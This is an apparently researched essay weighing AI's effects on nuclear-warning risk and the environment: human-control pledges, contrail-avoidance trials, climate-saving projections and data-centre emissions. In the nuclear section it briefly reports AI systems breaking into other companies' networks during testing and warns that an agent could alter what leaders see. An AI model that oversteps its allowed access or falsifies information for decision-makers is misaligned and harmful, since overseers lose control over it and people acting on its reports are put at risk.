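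Automation gets credit when there is good evidence that it worked. Many American F-16 fighters carry a system that takes over the controls if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, for instance because the pilot has blacked out. It follows fixed rules and is not AI in the modern sense, but the US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Flight data show the dive and the recovery, and the surviving pilot can describe them.

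Failures stay hidden too. The public learned about the Chinese ship only months later, and only because people talked to reporters. Comparing the numbers of known failures and successes therefore provides very little evidence about whether military AI has done more harm than good.

A military could find out more by running a new system alongside the old one for a year and recording the new system's answers without showing them to the officers on duty. At the 1980 rate, the trial would include about a hundred false alarms. Missile tests and space launches would show whether the system also detects real rockets. The trial could not show whether it recognises a real attack, because there would be none in the data.

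### What the promises of human control cover

On a generous count, seven of the nine nuclear states have pledged to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The pledges vary in strength and wording, so Schwartz and Horowitz count only four. France, Britain and the United States made theirs in a joint document in 2022. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) describes their statement as an echo of the 2022 document. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) proposes extending the agreement between Biden and Xi to every nuclear state, or asking leaders to make separate declarations if they cannot agree on a joint one.

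In December 2024 the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. A year later the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. A senior Trump administration official has told Politico that the administration also supports human control. But according to Futurism, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command.

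These promises differ in scope. Biden and Xi referred only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 document also covers actions critical to informing that decision. So did the American rules that accompanied National Security Memorandum 25, Biden's 2024 order on AI and national security. The Trump administration has revoked the memorandum, a move the three senators criticised.

Even the broader promise requires only that people stay in control and take part. In the case of the Chinese ship, people took part at every step, from questioning the chatbot and circulating the report to the officers' planning of the boarding. Nobody had handed a decision to a machine, yet the operation nearly went ahead because of a machine's mistake. A president with a few minutes to respond to a missile warning would have even less chance to trace its source.

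The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI could create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders. It recommends that governments examine conventional sensors and intelligence as well as nuclear systems. The association's more recent *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements between states that turn the general principle of human control into working safeguards.

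Keeping some sources of information separate would be a useful safeguard. If a satellite system and a radar network each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons, both will do so on the same day only about once in 2,700 years. If leaders instead rely on an AI system that merges the two and wrongly reports an attack on one day in 10,000, they will get a false alarm about once every 27 years, even though the AI system gives false alarms only a tenth as often as either sensor system.

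Agahi writes that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to develop technology that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence, partly to find connections that human analysts miss. It may well find them, but if officers can no longer consult the satellites and radars separately, they will lose the check that ended the false alarm of 1979.

Human control also depends on software staying within its limits. In 2026, as Biddle notes, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other companies' networks during testing. An agent with access to military networks could alter the information that leaders see, even if it was not connected to any weapon.

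A government can require separate sources, label AI-generated claims and verify them before aircraft take off. It can do this without signing a treaty or inspecting anyone else's computers. It also has a selfish reason to do so, because acting on a false report could bring retaliation on its own country. But each check takes time, and the American military is adopting AI largely to save time.

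## Estimates and trials of what AI could do for climate and nature

AI's successes are easier to find in climate work than in nuclear warning, because researchers can measure a building's energy use or photograph the sky behind an aircraft to check for contrails. But the large savings people quote are projections that assume whole industries adopt AI tools. The measured results are smaller, and many depend on what people do with the tools.

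### Two projections for 2035

One of the two main estimates comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. The IEA's *AI for energy optimisation* (2025), part of a longer report on energy and AI, considers only tools that already work somewhere and supposes that their use spreads through industry, transport and buildings. AI would then save 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, about 4% of the energy sector's emissions. (Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes a figure of around 5% from the same report.)

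The individual savings are modest. Energy-intensive factories save 2% to 6%, drivers save 5% to 10% through better routes or smoother driving, and buildings with modern controls save around 10%. The total is large only because the IEA assumes that many users adopt the tools, including 50% to 70% of road freight fleets, depending on the country. The IEA does not predict such wide adoption. It sees "currently no momentum" towards it and says the effect in 2035 could be marginal without it. If adoption were half what the IEA assumes, the saving would be about 0.7 billion tonnes, or 2%.

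The economist Nicholas Stern, who led a well-known British review of climate economics in 2006, reached a much higher estimate with colleagues. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) puts the saving at 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, counting each greenhouse gas as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. That is roughly 6% to 10% of today's greenhouse gas emissions. The estimate covers only electricity, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles, which together produce nearly half of the world's emissions.

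Stern and colleagues rated how affordable, attractive and accessible each low-carbon product would be in 2035, with and without AI. They then converted the ratings into market shares using the S-shaped curve along which earlier technologies spread, slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The results therefore depend heavily on their judgement of how much AI would improve each rating. Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement, because the consultancy Systemiq, where six of the eight authors work, does not make the data public.

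| Sector | What AI is assumed to achieve by 2035 | Yearly saving (billion tonnes) | Saving if adoption is half as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Solar and wind farms deliver up to 20% more power | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Meat and dairy | Substitutes take 18–50% of the market, instead of 8–14% | 0.9–3.0 | 0.1–0.9 |
| Light road vehicles | More shared trips, and electric car adoption 25–28 points higher | 0.5–0.6 | 0.3 |
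| Total | | 3.2–5.4 | 1.2–2.1 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, halves the market share of meat and dairy substitutes and halves AI's gains in the other two sectors. The total falls by more than half because substitutes would gain some market share even without AI. If substitutes reach 9% of the market instead of 18%, and would have reached 8% without AI, then AI adds only one percentage point.

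Stern and colleagues expect data centres to add 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes of emissions a year, clearly less than the savings they estimate from AI. If adoption were half what they assume, the ranges for savings and added emissions would overlap, and AI could increase emissions overall.

The electricity estimate also looks high. The output of a wind or solar farm depends mostly on the weather, and better grid management can only recover power that would otherwise be wasted. A 20% gain would be possible only if grids were wasting about a sixth of what the farms could deliver, and most waste far less. The IEA calculates that cutting the wasted share of the world's wind and solar power by one percentage point in 2035 would save about 0.12 billion tonnes. At that rate, saving 1.8 billion tonnes would require cutting that share by 15 points.

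In its 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035 if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. It also estimates that economic growth caused by AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4%. The two effects could roughly cancel out. The agency expects energy policy and energy technology to matter much more than AI-driven growth.

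### How well companies support their claims

*The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026), written by a clean energy analyst and published by the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels, examined 154 claims that AI reduces emissions. The claims came from eight prominent sources, including two chapters of the IEA report, the paper by Stern and colleagues, and publications by Google and Microsoft. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research, and 36% cited no evidence.

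Some of the evidence was very weak. Google said for years that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030. Joshi traced the figure to a 2021 blog post by the consultancy BCG, which based it on its experience with clients. Google also said its tool for mapping sunny roofs would help its partners cut emissions by 6 million tonnes in 2024, but that figure included savings from solar panels people would have installed anyway. Even the IEA relied on a website with no named authors for its claim that AI cut a cruise company's fuel use by 5%.

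Joshi also complains that companies blur the distinction between two kinds of AI. Of the 154 claims, 150 concerned what Joshi calls traditional AI, such as models that predict wind speeds or recognise trees in satellite images. Only four concerned general-purpose chatbots, which are a form of generative AI, the kind that accounts for much of the expected growth in electricity use. A wind forecast needs very little computing power, so a company cannot use it to justify a huge data centre for chatbots.

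The distinction is useful, but Joshi exaggerates the gap by classing as traditional both a chatbot trained only on climate reports and a generative model that designs chemicals. Stern and colleagues estimate that AI could bring the three sectors 36% closer to an ambitious path for reducing emissions, but Joshi misreports this as a promise to cut global emissions by 36%.

The blurring matters for AGI too, because a model that can only forecast contrails is little guide to what a machine with general intelligence would achieve. But the lack of chatbot successes in the documents Joshi reviewed is also weak evidence that AGI would not help, because those documents date from 2023 to 2025, before general-purpose models could do much original research.

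### Steering aircraft around contrails

The best trial of an AI climate tool concerns contrails, the white trails that form when water vapour freezes around soot from aircraft engines. Contrails trap heat, but by day they also reflect sunlight, which makes their daytime effect less certain. The research group Contrails.org estimates that they cause 1% to 2% of global warming (McDermott, 2026, *The UK and Google are testing changes to flight paths*). Lasting contrails form only in cold, humid air, which an aircraft can often avoid by flying a little higher or lower.

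Sankar, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance*, tested contrail avoidance on American Airlines flights from the United States to Europe over 17 weeks in early 2025. Every two or three weeks, they randomly assigned each route to a treatment group or a control group. A machine-learning model predicted where contrails would form. If a flight in the treatment group was likely to cause substantial warming, the planning software offered the dispatcher an optional route that avoided the worst areas. After the trial, another program matched contrails in satellite images to individual flights.

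The 1,232 eligible flights in the treatment group produced 11.6% less contrail per kilometre than the control group. Dispatchers chose the new route for only 190 of them, and only 112 flew it as planned. Those 112 produced 62% less contrail, with no significant difference in fuel use.

Both results may be too favourable. Dispatchers accepted fewer of the new routes when they were busy, for instance during storms, so the 112 flights may have faced unusual weather. When Sankar and colleagues instead compared each flight with the ordinary plan for the same trip, the predicted reduction was 49%. The new routes should also account for only about 5 percentage points of the 11.6% overall reduction, since about 15% of flights received one and those flights produced about 30% less contrail. The rest may well be chance, as the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 20%.

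The technique worked when people used it, but they seldom did. Dispatchers told the researchers that crews disliked climbing and descending mid-flight, that turbulence sometimes ruled out the new route, and that the software made some routes awkward to plan. Better software may solve some of these problems. Newsday reports that Google wants to add contrail forecasts to other companies' planning systems as well.

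A British project called Operation Blue Skies will test contrail avoidance across a whole region of the North Atlantic in the winters of 2026–27 and 2027–28. Air traffic controllers will tell aircraft to change height by up to 2,000 feet, so the trial will not rely on dispatchers to volunteer. McDermott reports that around 10,000 flights will pass through during the tests and that 1% to 5% of them will divert. According to Imperial College London's *World’s first trial to test if flightpath changes could cut aviation’s climate impact*, the region accounts for about 5% of the warming from contrails worldwide, and scientists from Imperial and Cambridge will evaluate the results independently.

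If every airline in the world matched the 62% reduction, global warming would fall by about 1%. The benefit would come quickly because contrails last only minutes or hours. But aircraft would have to keep avoiding them, and would still emit carbon dioxide.

### Weather, buildings, leaks and forests

Weather forecasting is the clearest case of AI moving from research into everyday use. Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast model on almost forty years of weather records and tested it on a later year. The model beat the leading European physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own AI model alongside its physics-based one. Google's flood forecasts cover more than 80 countries and give up to five days' warning.

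These forecasts can save many lives, but they mostly help people cope with climate change rather than slow it. They cut emissions when they help a grid use more wind and solar power. The French and Belgian grid operators already use AI to predict imbalances between supply and demand. The most repeated result in this field is DeepMind's 2019 report that its forecasts raised the value of wind power by roughly 20%. That figure is the company's own and measures the price of the electricity rather than the carbon dioxide saved.

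Trials of building controls provide more direct evidence. DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane let an AI system run the cooling plants at two commercial sites, where it used about 9% and 13% less energy than the existing controls. However, many older buildings have no digital controls for an AI system to operate, and the IEA expects this to change little in poorer countries over the next decade.

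AI can also find methane leaks. Methane is a powerful greenhouse gas, and oil, gas and coal operations release about 140 million tonnes of it a year. Companies now inspect some sites only a few times a year, and the IEA estimates that monitoring these sites continuously could prevent nearly 2 million tonnes of emissions. Companies can often sell the gas they save, so leaks should be one of the easiest problems to fix.

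A United Nations programme already uses AI to search satellite images for large methane leaks and alerts the governments and companies responsible. Only about 1% of its alerts led to a response in 2024, though the share had risen to 12% by late 2025.

A trial in the Peruvian Amazon that also paid people to act had much better results. Tara Slough and colleagues worked with 76 indigenous communities and randomly chose about half to receive satellite alerts of forest clearing generated by a machine-learning program. They trained and paid local people to check each site. Forest loss fell by about half in the first year and a fifth in the second, compared with the other communities. The trial cannot separate the effect of the alerts from that of the training and wages, but the alerts would probably have achieved little if nobody had checked the sites.

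AI has produced results in materials and fusion research, but they have yet to cut emissions. DeepMind's GNoME predicted more than 2 million new crystal structures, some of which might improve batteries or solar cells, though two materials scientists who examined a sample found little that was both new and useful. Another DeepMind system learned to control the superheated gas inside a Swiss fusion reactor, but no fusion reactor yet supplies power to a grid.

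### What AGI could add

AGI might invent things much faster than people. That would be valuable because energy inventions have taken more than 30 years on average to reach the market and another 20 to reach mass use, according to the IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*.

Suppose AGI designed an ideal clean energy source and cut the first stage to one year, but the second still took 20 because people had to build the factories and power lines. If emissions stayed at today's level of about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, the world would emit another 800 billion tonnes over those 21 years. That would add about 0.35°C of warming, on the usual estimate of 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes. If AGI also halved the construction time, the extra warming would be about 0.2°C.

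Cheap clean energy could also increase the nuclear danger. Conventional reactors usually need enriched uranium, and the equipment that enriches fuel can also make material for bombs. Fusion reactors need no uranium, but a government could use the neutrons they produce to turn uranium into plutonium. Inspectors could probably detect this if governments let them in.

AGI might also make it cheaper to remove carbon dioxide from the air, but it could not reduce the energy needed below the physical minimum of 120 kilowatt-hours a tonne. Current machines use well over ten times that. At 2,000 kilowatt-hours a tonne, removing 10 billion tonnes a year would take about two-thirds of the electricity the world now generates. Machines that used only the minimum would need about 4%. Even at 10 billion tonnes a year, reversing a tenth of a degree of warming would take more than 20 years.

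The prospect of cheap removal may do harm if it persuades governments to put off cutting emissions. If the invention arrives late or costs more than they hoped, they will have a larger problem and less time to solve it. Hassabis's hope that technology will make up for a lack of collective action carries the same risk.

Climate engineering with reflective particles would work much faster, within a year or so, and AGI might predict the effects on each region's rainfall. It might also show whether the particles had caused a particular drought, which would make it easier to settle disputes and compensate farmers. But the predictions could only be tested on the Earth itself, and a government that trusted them too much could harm millions of people before it discovered the mistake.

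The particles would also fall out of the air within a year or two, so someone would have to keep replacing them. If a war stopped the flights after decades of rising emissions, most of the warming they had prevented would return within a decade or two, too fast for many plants and animals to adapt. The particles would do almost nothing about the carbon dioxide that is making the oceans more acidic.

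### Species that invention cannot bring back

New technology can do less for biodiversity than for the climate, because a future machine could remove carbon dioxide emitted today but could not easily restore an extinct species. In 2019 the UN-backed scientific panel on biodiversity estimated that around a million species face extinction. It ranked changes in the use of land and sea as the main cause of damage to nature, followed by hunting, fishing and logging. Climate change came third, so clean energy alone would leave the two largest causes in place. If that energy were cheap, it might even make them worse by powering trawlers, mines and irrigation pumps.

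Substitutes for meat and dairy might help more. Raising livestock and growing their feed takes up roughly three-quarters of the world's farmland, so a cheap substitute that people preferred could free a large area for forests and grassland. The food estimate by Stern and colleagues may therefore matter more for wildlife than for the climate. It is also their most speculative figure, because it assumes that AI will find proteins with better taste and texture and that customers will accept them. Even if they do, landowners might use the freed land for something else.

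AI has made it much easier to count animals. In a 2018 study, a model learned to identify the animals in 3.2 million photographs taken by automatic cameras in the Serengeti. It could label 99% of the photographs as accurately as human volunteers, saving more than eight years of full-time work. Conservationists now widely use similar tools on photographs and on recordings of birds and whales.

Better counts can matter a great deal. In the 1980s Canadian government scientists badly overestimated the number of cod off Newfoundland, partly because fishing boats kept finding the remaining shoals. When the scientists corrected the error and advised much lower catches, ministers still allowed more fishing than that. The stock collapsed, and more than thirty years later it has not returned to its former size. Better software might have caught the scientists' error, but it would not have made ministers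 follow the scientific advice.

About ten vaquitas remain. These small porpoises live only in Mexico's Gulf of California, where they drown in nets that poachers set for fish. The cause is known, but Mexico has not managed to enforce its ban on the nets. AI could help patrols find the poachers' boats, but if AGI takes twenty years to arrive, the vaquita might already be extinct.

Some people hope AGI could recreate lost species from their DNA. In 2025 the American company Colossal announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, which died out more than 10,000 years ago. It had made 20 changes to the genes of grey wolves, so most biologists consider the animals modified grey wolves. AGI might make a far closer copy, but only of species whose DNA has survived, and most species at risk are insects and other small creatures that nobody has sampled or even named. A recreated animal would also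 need a habitat, enough unrelated mates and, in many species, parents to teach it how to live.

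## Measured energy use, emissions and industrial uses of AI

Most of the savings people expect from AI are still to come, but data centres already use electricity and water. This consumption and the emissions from making chips and constructing buildings are AI's direct effects on the environment. Indirect effects come from what people do with AI. For example, emissions fall when a factory uses it to waste less heat and rise when an oil company uses it to drill faster. The direct effects are much better documented because companies are billed for the resources they use.

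### How much electricity AI uses

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world total, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, enough for about 100,000 American homes for a year.) Their use grew by 17% in 2025, to 485 terawatt-hours. The IEA expects it to reach about 950 in 2030, around 3% of world demand.

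The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres used 1.7% of it. They accounted for about a twelfth of that year's growth in demand. The main causes of growth were industry, household appliances and commercial buildings, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026).

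Nobody knows exactly how much of this is due to AI, because one data centre may run a chatbot, store photographs and choose advertisements, and companies rarely publish the split. The IEA tracks AI-focused data centres separately, and their electricity use grew by 50% in 2025. All data centres together used 70 terawatt-hours more in 2025 than in 2024, so unless conventional ones cut their use, AI-focused ones added at most 70. Since that was growth of 50%, they used roughly 210 terawatt-hours at most in 2025, or 0.7% of the world's electricity. AI's total could be higher, because conventional data centres run some AI too.

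The IEA expects emissions from data centres' electricity to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's total. This implies roughly 175 million tonnes now, less than 0.5% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels. AI is therefore a small cause of climate change so far, and the worry is how fast its emissions are growing.

### Why efficiency has not cut the total

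According to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, a rate the agency calls unprecedented in the history of energy. Simple AI text queries would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year if they replaced every conventional internet search. The report also states that today's data-centre electricity could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year.

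Total consumption has risen anyway, partly because of the rebound effect, in which a gain in efficiency leads to extra use that cancels part or all of the saving. Suppose a new chip needs 20% less electricity for each task. If people run the same number of tasks, consumption falls by 20%. If the lower cost leads them to run 25% more tasks, the saving disappears, and if they run 30% more, consumption rises by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

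The tasks people use AI for also change. Generating video, reasoning at length or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. If a user replaces each text answer with an agent task that needs 1,000 times the energy, and efficiency improves tenfold, that user's consumption still rises a hundredfold.

People also use AI more because it has become more capable, so not all of this growth should be counted as rebound. Some of it might have happened even if each task still took as much electricity. To measure the rebound, researchers would need to know how much use would have grown without the efficiency gains.

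The historical record is mixed on whether demand outgrows gains in efficiency. By 2000, light in Britain cost less than a three-thousandth of its price in 1800, and the average person used about 6,500 times as much, although people were also far richer. In data centres, however, efficiency kept up with demand for most of a decade. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the computing done in data centres rose by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their energy use rose by only 6%. Efficiency gains have since fallen behind demand.

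Paul Brockway and colleagues concluded in a 2021 review that rebound may cancel more than half of the energy savings expected from efficiency across whole economies. For example, a driver whose route planner cuts fuel use by 5% has a little more money to spend, perhaps on a longer trip. Projections of the energy AI could save may therefore be too high if they ignore rebound.

### New gas plants and clean power contracts

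Data-centre developers in the United States often wait years for a grid connection, so some are building their own gas plants. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power could supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. By spring 2026, work had begun on only about a fifth of the American projects. On-site plants also need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand to ensure a steady supply.

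Utilities are building gas plants for data centres too. *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (Harder, 2026) reports that the utility Entergy is pursuing seven gas units in Louisiana, with a combined capacity of more than 5,200 megawatts, to serve Meta. If they ran 60% of the time at the emission rate of an efficient gas plant, they would release about 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, compared with Meta's entire reported footprint of 11.9 million tonnes in 2025. Gas plants can run for decades, so these decisions will affect emissions long after today's AI models are obsolete.

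Evidence on coal is thinner. Shareholders who filed a resolution at Meta say the company's growing electricity demand delayed the closure of a coal plant in Nebraska, according to PRI's *Report or address data center climate goals at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Utilities usually have several reasons for keeping an old plant open, so it is hard to say how much of the delay Meta caused.

The same companies are also among the world's largest buyers of clean power. Google signed contracts for more than 12 gigawatts in 2025, more than in the previous two years combined, according to its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026). Amazon's renewable projects will total 42 gigawatts once they are all operating. Microsoft has contracted for up to 40 gigawatts of renewable power, of which 19 are operating, according to its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026). Meta has contracted for more than 30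 gigawatts, less than half of which is operating so far.

Some of this money supports technologies that other buyers avoid as too risky. Amazon has invested in X-energy, which plans to bring 5 gigawatts of small nuclear reactors to the American grid by 2039, and Google has agreed to buy 200 megawatts from a fusion plant. Data centres also need batteries, because the load from AI servers can swing by more than half within a second. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. Early purchases like these could make these technologies cheaper for everyone, as German subsidies did for solar panels.

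However, contracts for clean power do not always increase its supply. Amazon's agreement with Talen Energy covers 1,900 megawatts of nuclear power through 2042. Amazon argues that such contracts help keep existing reactors from closing, which is a benefit if they would otherwise have closed. If not, Amazon gets the clean electricity and other customers have to get theirs from other sources.

### What the companies report

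Companies can publish two figures for the emissions from their electricity. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the grid that supplies them. The market-based figure uses the emissions of the power they have contracted to buy. Suppose a data centre uses 100 million kilowatt-hours a year on a coal-heavy grid that emits 0.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Its location-based emissions are 70,000 tonnes. If the owner buys certificates for the same amount of wind power, its market-based emissions are zero, although the data centre still depends on the same coal plants.

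A long-term contract can help a developer borrow money to build a wind farm, while a certificate from an old wind farm probably changes nothing. Both lower the market-based figure by the same amount and barely change the location-based figure. For 2024, Meta's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* (2025) gives a location-based figure of 5,967,348 tonnes and a market-based figure of 1,358 tonnes. Two companies may also claim the same clean electricity. Google's parent company, Alphabet, acknowledges this risk for countries outside Europe in the schedule attached to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*.

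The table below combines these accounts with Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) and figures for Meta from Heather Clancy's *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (2026). The totals include suppliers' emissions. Microsoft's figures are for the year to June 2025, and the others are for calendar 2025. Net zero means cutting emissions and removing as much carbon dioxide as the company still emits, and carbon negative means removing more than it emits.

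| Company | Reported emissions (million tonnes) | Change in a year | Total with location-based electricity | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80.9 | +16% | Not given in its data table | Net zero by 2040 |
| Microsoft | 20.3 | +25% | 29.6 | Carbon negative by 2030 |
| Google | 18.8 | +18% | 31.2 | Net zero by 2030 |
| Meta | 11.9 | +45% | 21.7 | Net zero by 2030, under review |

According to ESG Dive, Google leaves some food and other purchases out of the total it counts towards its goals, so its 18% rise may be in a total smaller than 18.8 million tonnes. Amazon's total includes its delivery business, and only 5% of that total comes from the electricity it buys. The four companies together reported about 132 million tonnes, roughly 0.25% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and AI caused only part of that.

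The companies are nonetheless moving away from their targets. Amazon's emissions were 58% higher in 2025 than in 2019, and Microsoft's were 58% higher than in its 2020 financial year. Google's have risen more than 80% since 2019, according to Trellis' *Google’s AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*. Meta still lists a goal of keeping its suppliers' emissions at or below their 2021 level by the end of 2031, but in 2025 they were more than twice that level. Amazon's sustainability chief, Kara Hurst, expects the company's footprint to keep growing for years (McDonnell (2026), *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says*).

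Accounting methods can hide or exaggerate changes in emissions. Brandt (2026) reports in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that Google cut its operational emissions by 2% in 2025. Google's electricity use rose by 37% that year, and the cut appears only because the company uses the market-based method. The same method exaggerated the rise in Microsoft's emissions from electricity, which increased tenfold, from 0.26 to 2.7 million tonnes, largely because the company stopped buying certificates from existing renewable plants and put the money into longer contracts for new ones. This increase accounts for about 60% of the rise in Microsoft's total reported footprint. Under the location-based method, its electricity emissions rose by only 21%. The new contracts probably did more for the climate than the certificates, even though the switch raised Microsoft's reported total.

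These four companies have some of the world's best AI, enormous revenues and public climate pledges, yet their emissions have grown substantially. This is fairly strong evidence against assuming that whoever has powerful AI will use it to protect the climate. When the pledges conflicted with the race to build data centres, the companies mostly chose to build. AGI might be different, but the companies trying to develop it are under the same competitive pressure.

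### Water and neighbours

Many data centres cool their servers by evaporating water. Alphabet consumed 41 billion litres (10.9 billion gallons) in 2025, about as much as American golf courses use in a week. Microsoft consumed 8.2 billion litres in its 2025 financial year, twice as much as five years earlier.

World totals matter less for water than for carbon dioxide, because water shortages are local. Nearly half of Microsoft's water consumption was in areas where water is already scarce. Meta cut its direct consumption by 4% in 2025 but consumed 24% more in highly water-stressed regions. Companies pay for projects that return water to rivers and aquifers, and Microsoft says it now replenishes more than it withdraws. These projects do little for a town beside a data centre if they are elsewhere.

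Power plants also use water. Of the four companies, only Meta discloses how much is used to generate its electricity. That estimate rose 37% in 2025, before accounting for Meta's clean-energy purchases.

Data centres can also affect other customers' electricity bills. If power is scarce, a new data centre may force a utility to build power plants and lines, and other customers may pay for some of them. But if the grid has spare capacity, a large, steady customer helps to pay for the existing grid, and bills may fall.

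### Helping oil companies and advertisers

Oil companies use AI to interpret seismic surveys, decide where to drill and keep pumps running. In 2019 ExxonMobil said that Microsoft's technology, including machine learning, could help it produce up to 50,000 more barrels a day in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico by 2025. Burning that much oil would release nearly 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 40% of the emissions Microsoft reported for its 2025 financial year. Microsoft would not have to count these emissions, because companies' emissions accounts leave out what customers do with their software.

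That figure was a forecast by a company promoting a deal. Also, extra oil from one producer partly replaces oil from others. A study of Californian oil estimated that each barrel left in the ground cuts world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 of a barrel. If each extra barrel produced raises consumption by the same amount, the deal would have added roughly 2 to 5 million tonnes a year.

AI can also make oil production cleaner. Abu Dhabi's national oil company, ADNOC, said AI generated $500 million in value for it in 2023 and avoided up to a million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions over 2022 and 2023. But burning the oil ADNOC produces in a year releases more than 400 million tonnes. Technology companies also have some say in whether their AI is used to produce oil. Google said in 2020 that it would stop building custom AI tools for extracting oil and gas.

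Advertising is harder to assess. Meta reported in July 2025 that a new AI model had raised "conversions", which are purchases or other actions that advertisers want from people who see their advertisements, by about 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. Some of the buyers would have bought a similar product elsewhere, and buyers have less left to spend on other things, such as flights. The British campaign group Purpose Disruptors estimated that advertising added 32% to the average Briton's carbon footprint in 2022, but it treated the sales that advertisers credit to their campaigns as extra consumption, so the real effect is probably much smaller. Still, the environmental case for AI would be weaker if it reduced a factory's energy use but also increased sales of the factory's products.

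### Why the savings do not cancel the footprint

The IEA's figures for 2035 are 350 million tonnes of emissions from data centres and 1.4 billion tonnes saved by AI. The savings figure is four times as large, but it is less certain because it depends on adoption that may never happen, while the emissions figure extends something people already measure.

AI's emissions and the emissions it saves also occur at different times. Carbon dioxide emitted because of a data centre in 2026 will still be warming the planet in 2035, whether or not AI reduces emissions elsewhere. Better route planning at a trucking firm also doesn't reduce the emissions from another company's data centre.

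Google's own estimates have a similar weakness, because they compare what happened with an imagined case in which its products or policies did not exist. Google says nine of its products helped others cut emissions by 41 million tonnes in 2025, more than twice its own reported emissions, and that efficiency and clean energy avoided another 58 million tonnes in its operations and supply chain. These may be reasonable guesses, but an auditor cannot check what drivers would have done without Google Maps in the way they can check an electricity bill.

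A fairer test compares emissions with and without each use of AI, including those from the electricity it needs. Contrail forecasting might pass easily, but video generation would need some other justification, such as entertainment.

### If AGI made the economy grow much faster

The IEA estimates that AI-driven growth would raise energy demand by only 1% to 4% in 2035. It assumes that most of the growth comes in office work and in rich countries, where extra output needs relatively little energy. The estimate would not apply to AGI that could run factories, mines and building sites, where extra output needs more energy.

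Economists say growth has decoupled from environmental harm when output rises faster than the harm. The decoupling is relative if the harm still grows and absolute if it falls. The distinction matters for the climate because warming depends on total emissions. Between 2019 and 2025, Amazon's emissions per dollar of revenue fell by 38%, which the company offers as proof that it is decoupling growth from emissions. This decoupling was only relative, because revenue rose by 156% and total emissions grew to about 1.6 times their 2019 level (2.56 × 0.62).

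Britain has roughly halved the greenhouse gases it emits at home since 1990 while its economy has grown by about 80%. Moving factories abroad explains part of that, but Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel found in 2023 that 11 rich countries had cut their carbon dioxide emissions while their economies grew, even when emissions from making imported goods were counted. They calculated that at the pace achieved from 2013 to 2019, those countries would take more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95%. A 2020 review of 835 studies by Helmut Haberl and colleagues found that resource use and emissions often grew more slowly than the economy but rarely fell while it grew.

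The evidence is worse for materials. The world extracted about 30 billion tonnes of metals, minerals, fuels and crops in 1970 and more than 100 billion in 2024. Economic output grew faster, so this too is relative decoupling, but producing more value per tonne does not reduce the damage done by extracting each tonne, such as clearing forest for a mine.

At the 25% yearly growth that some economists expect from full automation, output would rise more than ninefold in a decade. To keep emissions level, emissions per dollar of output would have to fall by 20% a year, at least ten times as fast as the 1% to 2% a year seen since 1990. AGI might speed up that decline by designing better technology, and much of the new output might be medicine or software, which need little steel.

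Growth in energy use would face limits even if the energy were clean. If energy use grew by 25% a year and the energy came from fusion or fission, after roughly 19 years the waste heat alone would warm the Earth about as strongly as today's greenhouse gases do. Solar power largely avoids this problem, because much of the sunlight it captures would have turned into heat anyway, but the panels would need a great deal of land.

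## What the public, experts and forecasters expect

No pollster seems to have asked whether AI or AGI would make nuclear war or ecological collapse less likely. Pollsters have asked related questions, such as whether AI will help the environment and whether it threatens human survival. Nearly all of these polls are American.

### The environment and war

In the closest poll, AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025), Americans were nearly twice as likely to think AI would hurt the environment as to think it would help. So at most a little over a third expected it to help, and probably far fewer, since some people must have been undecided.

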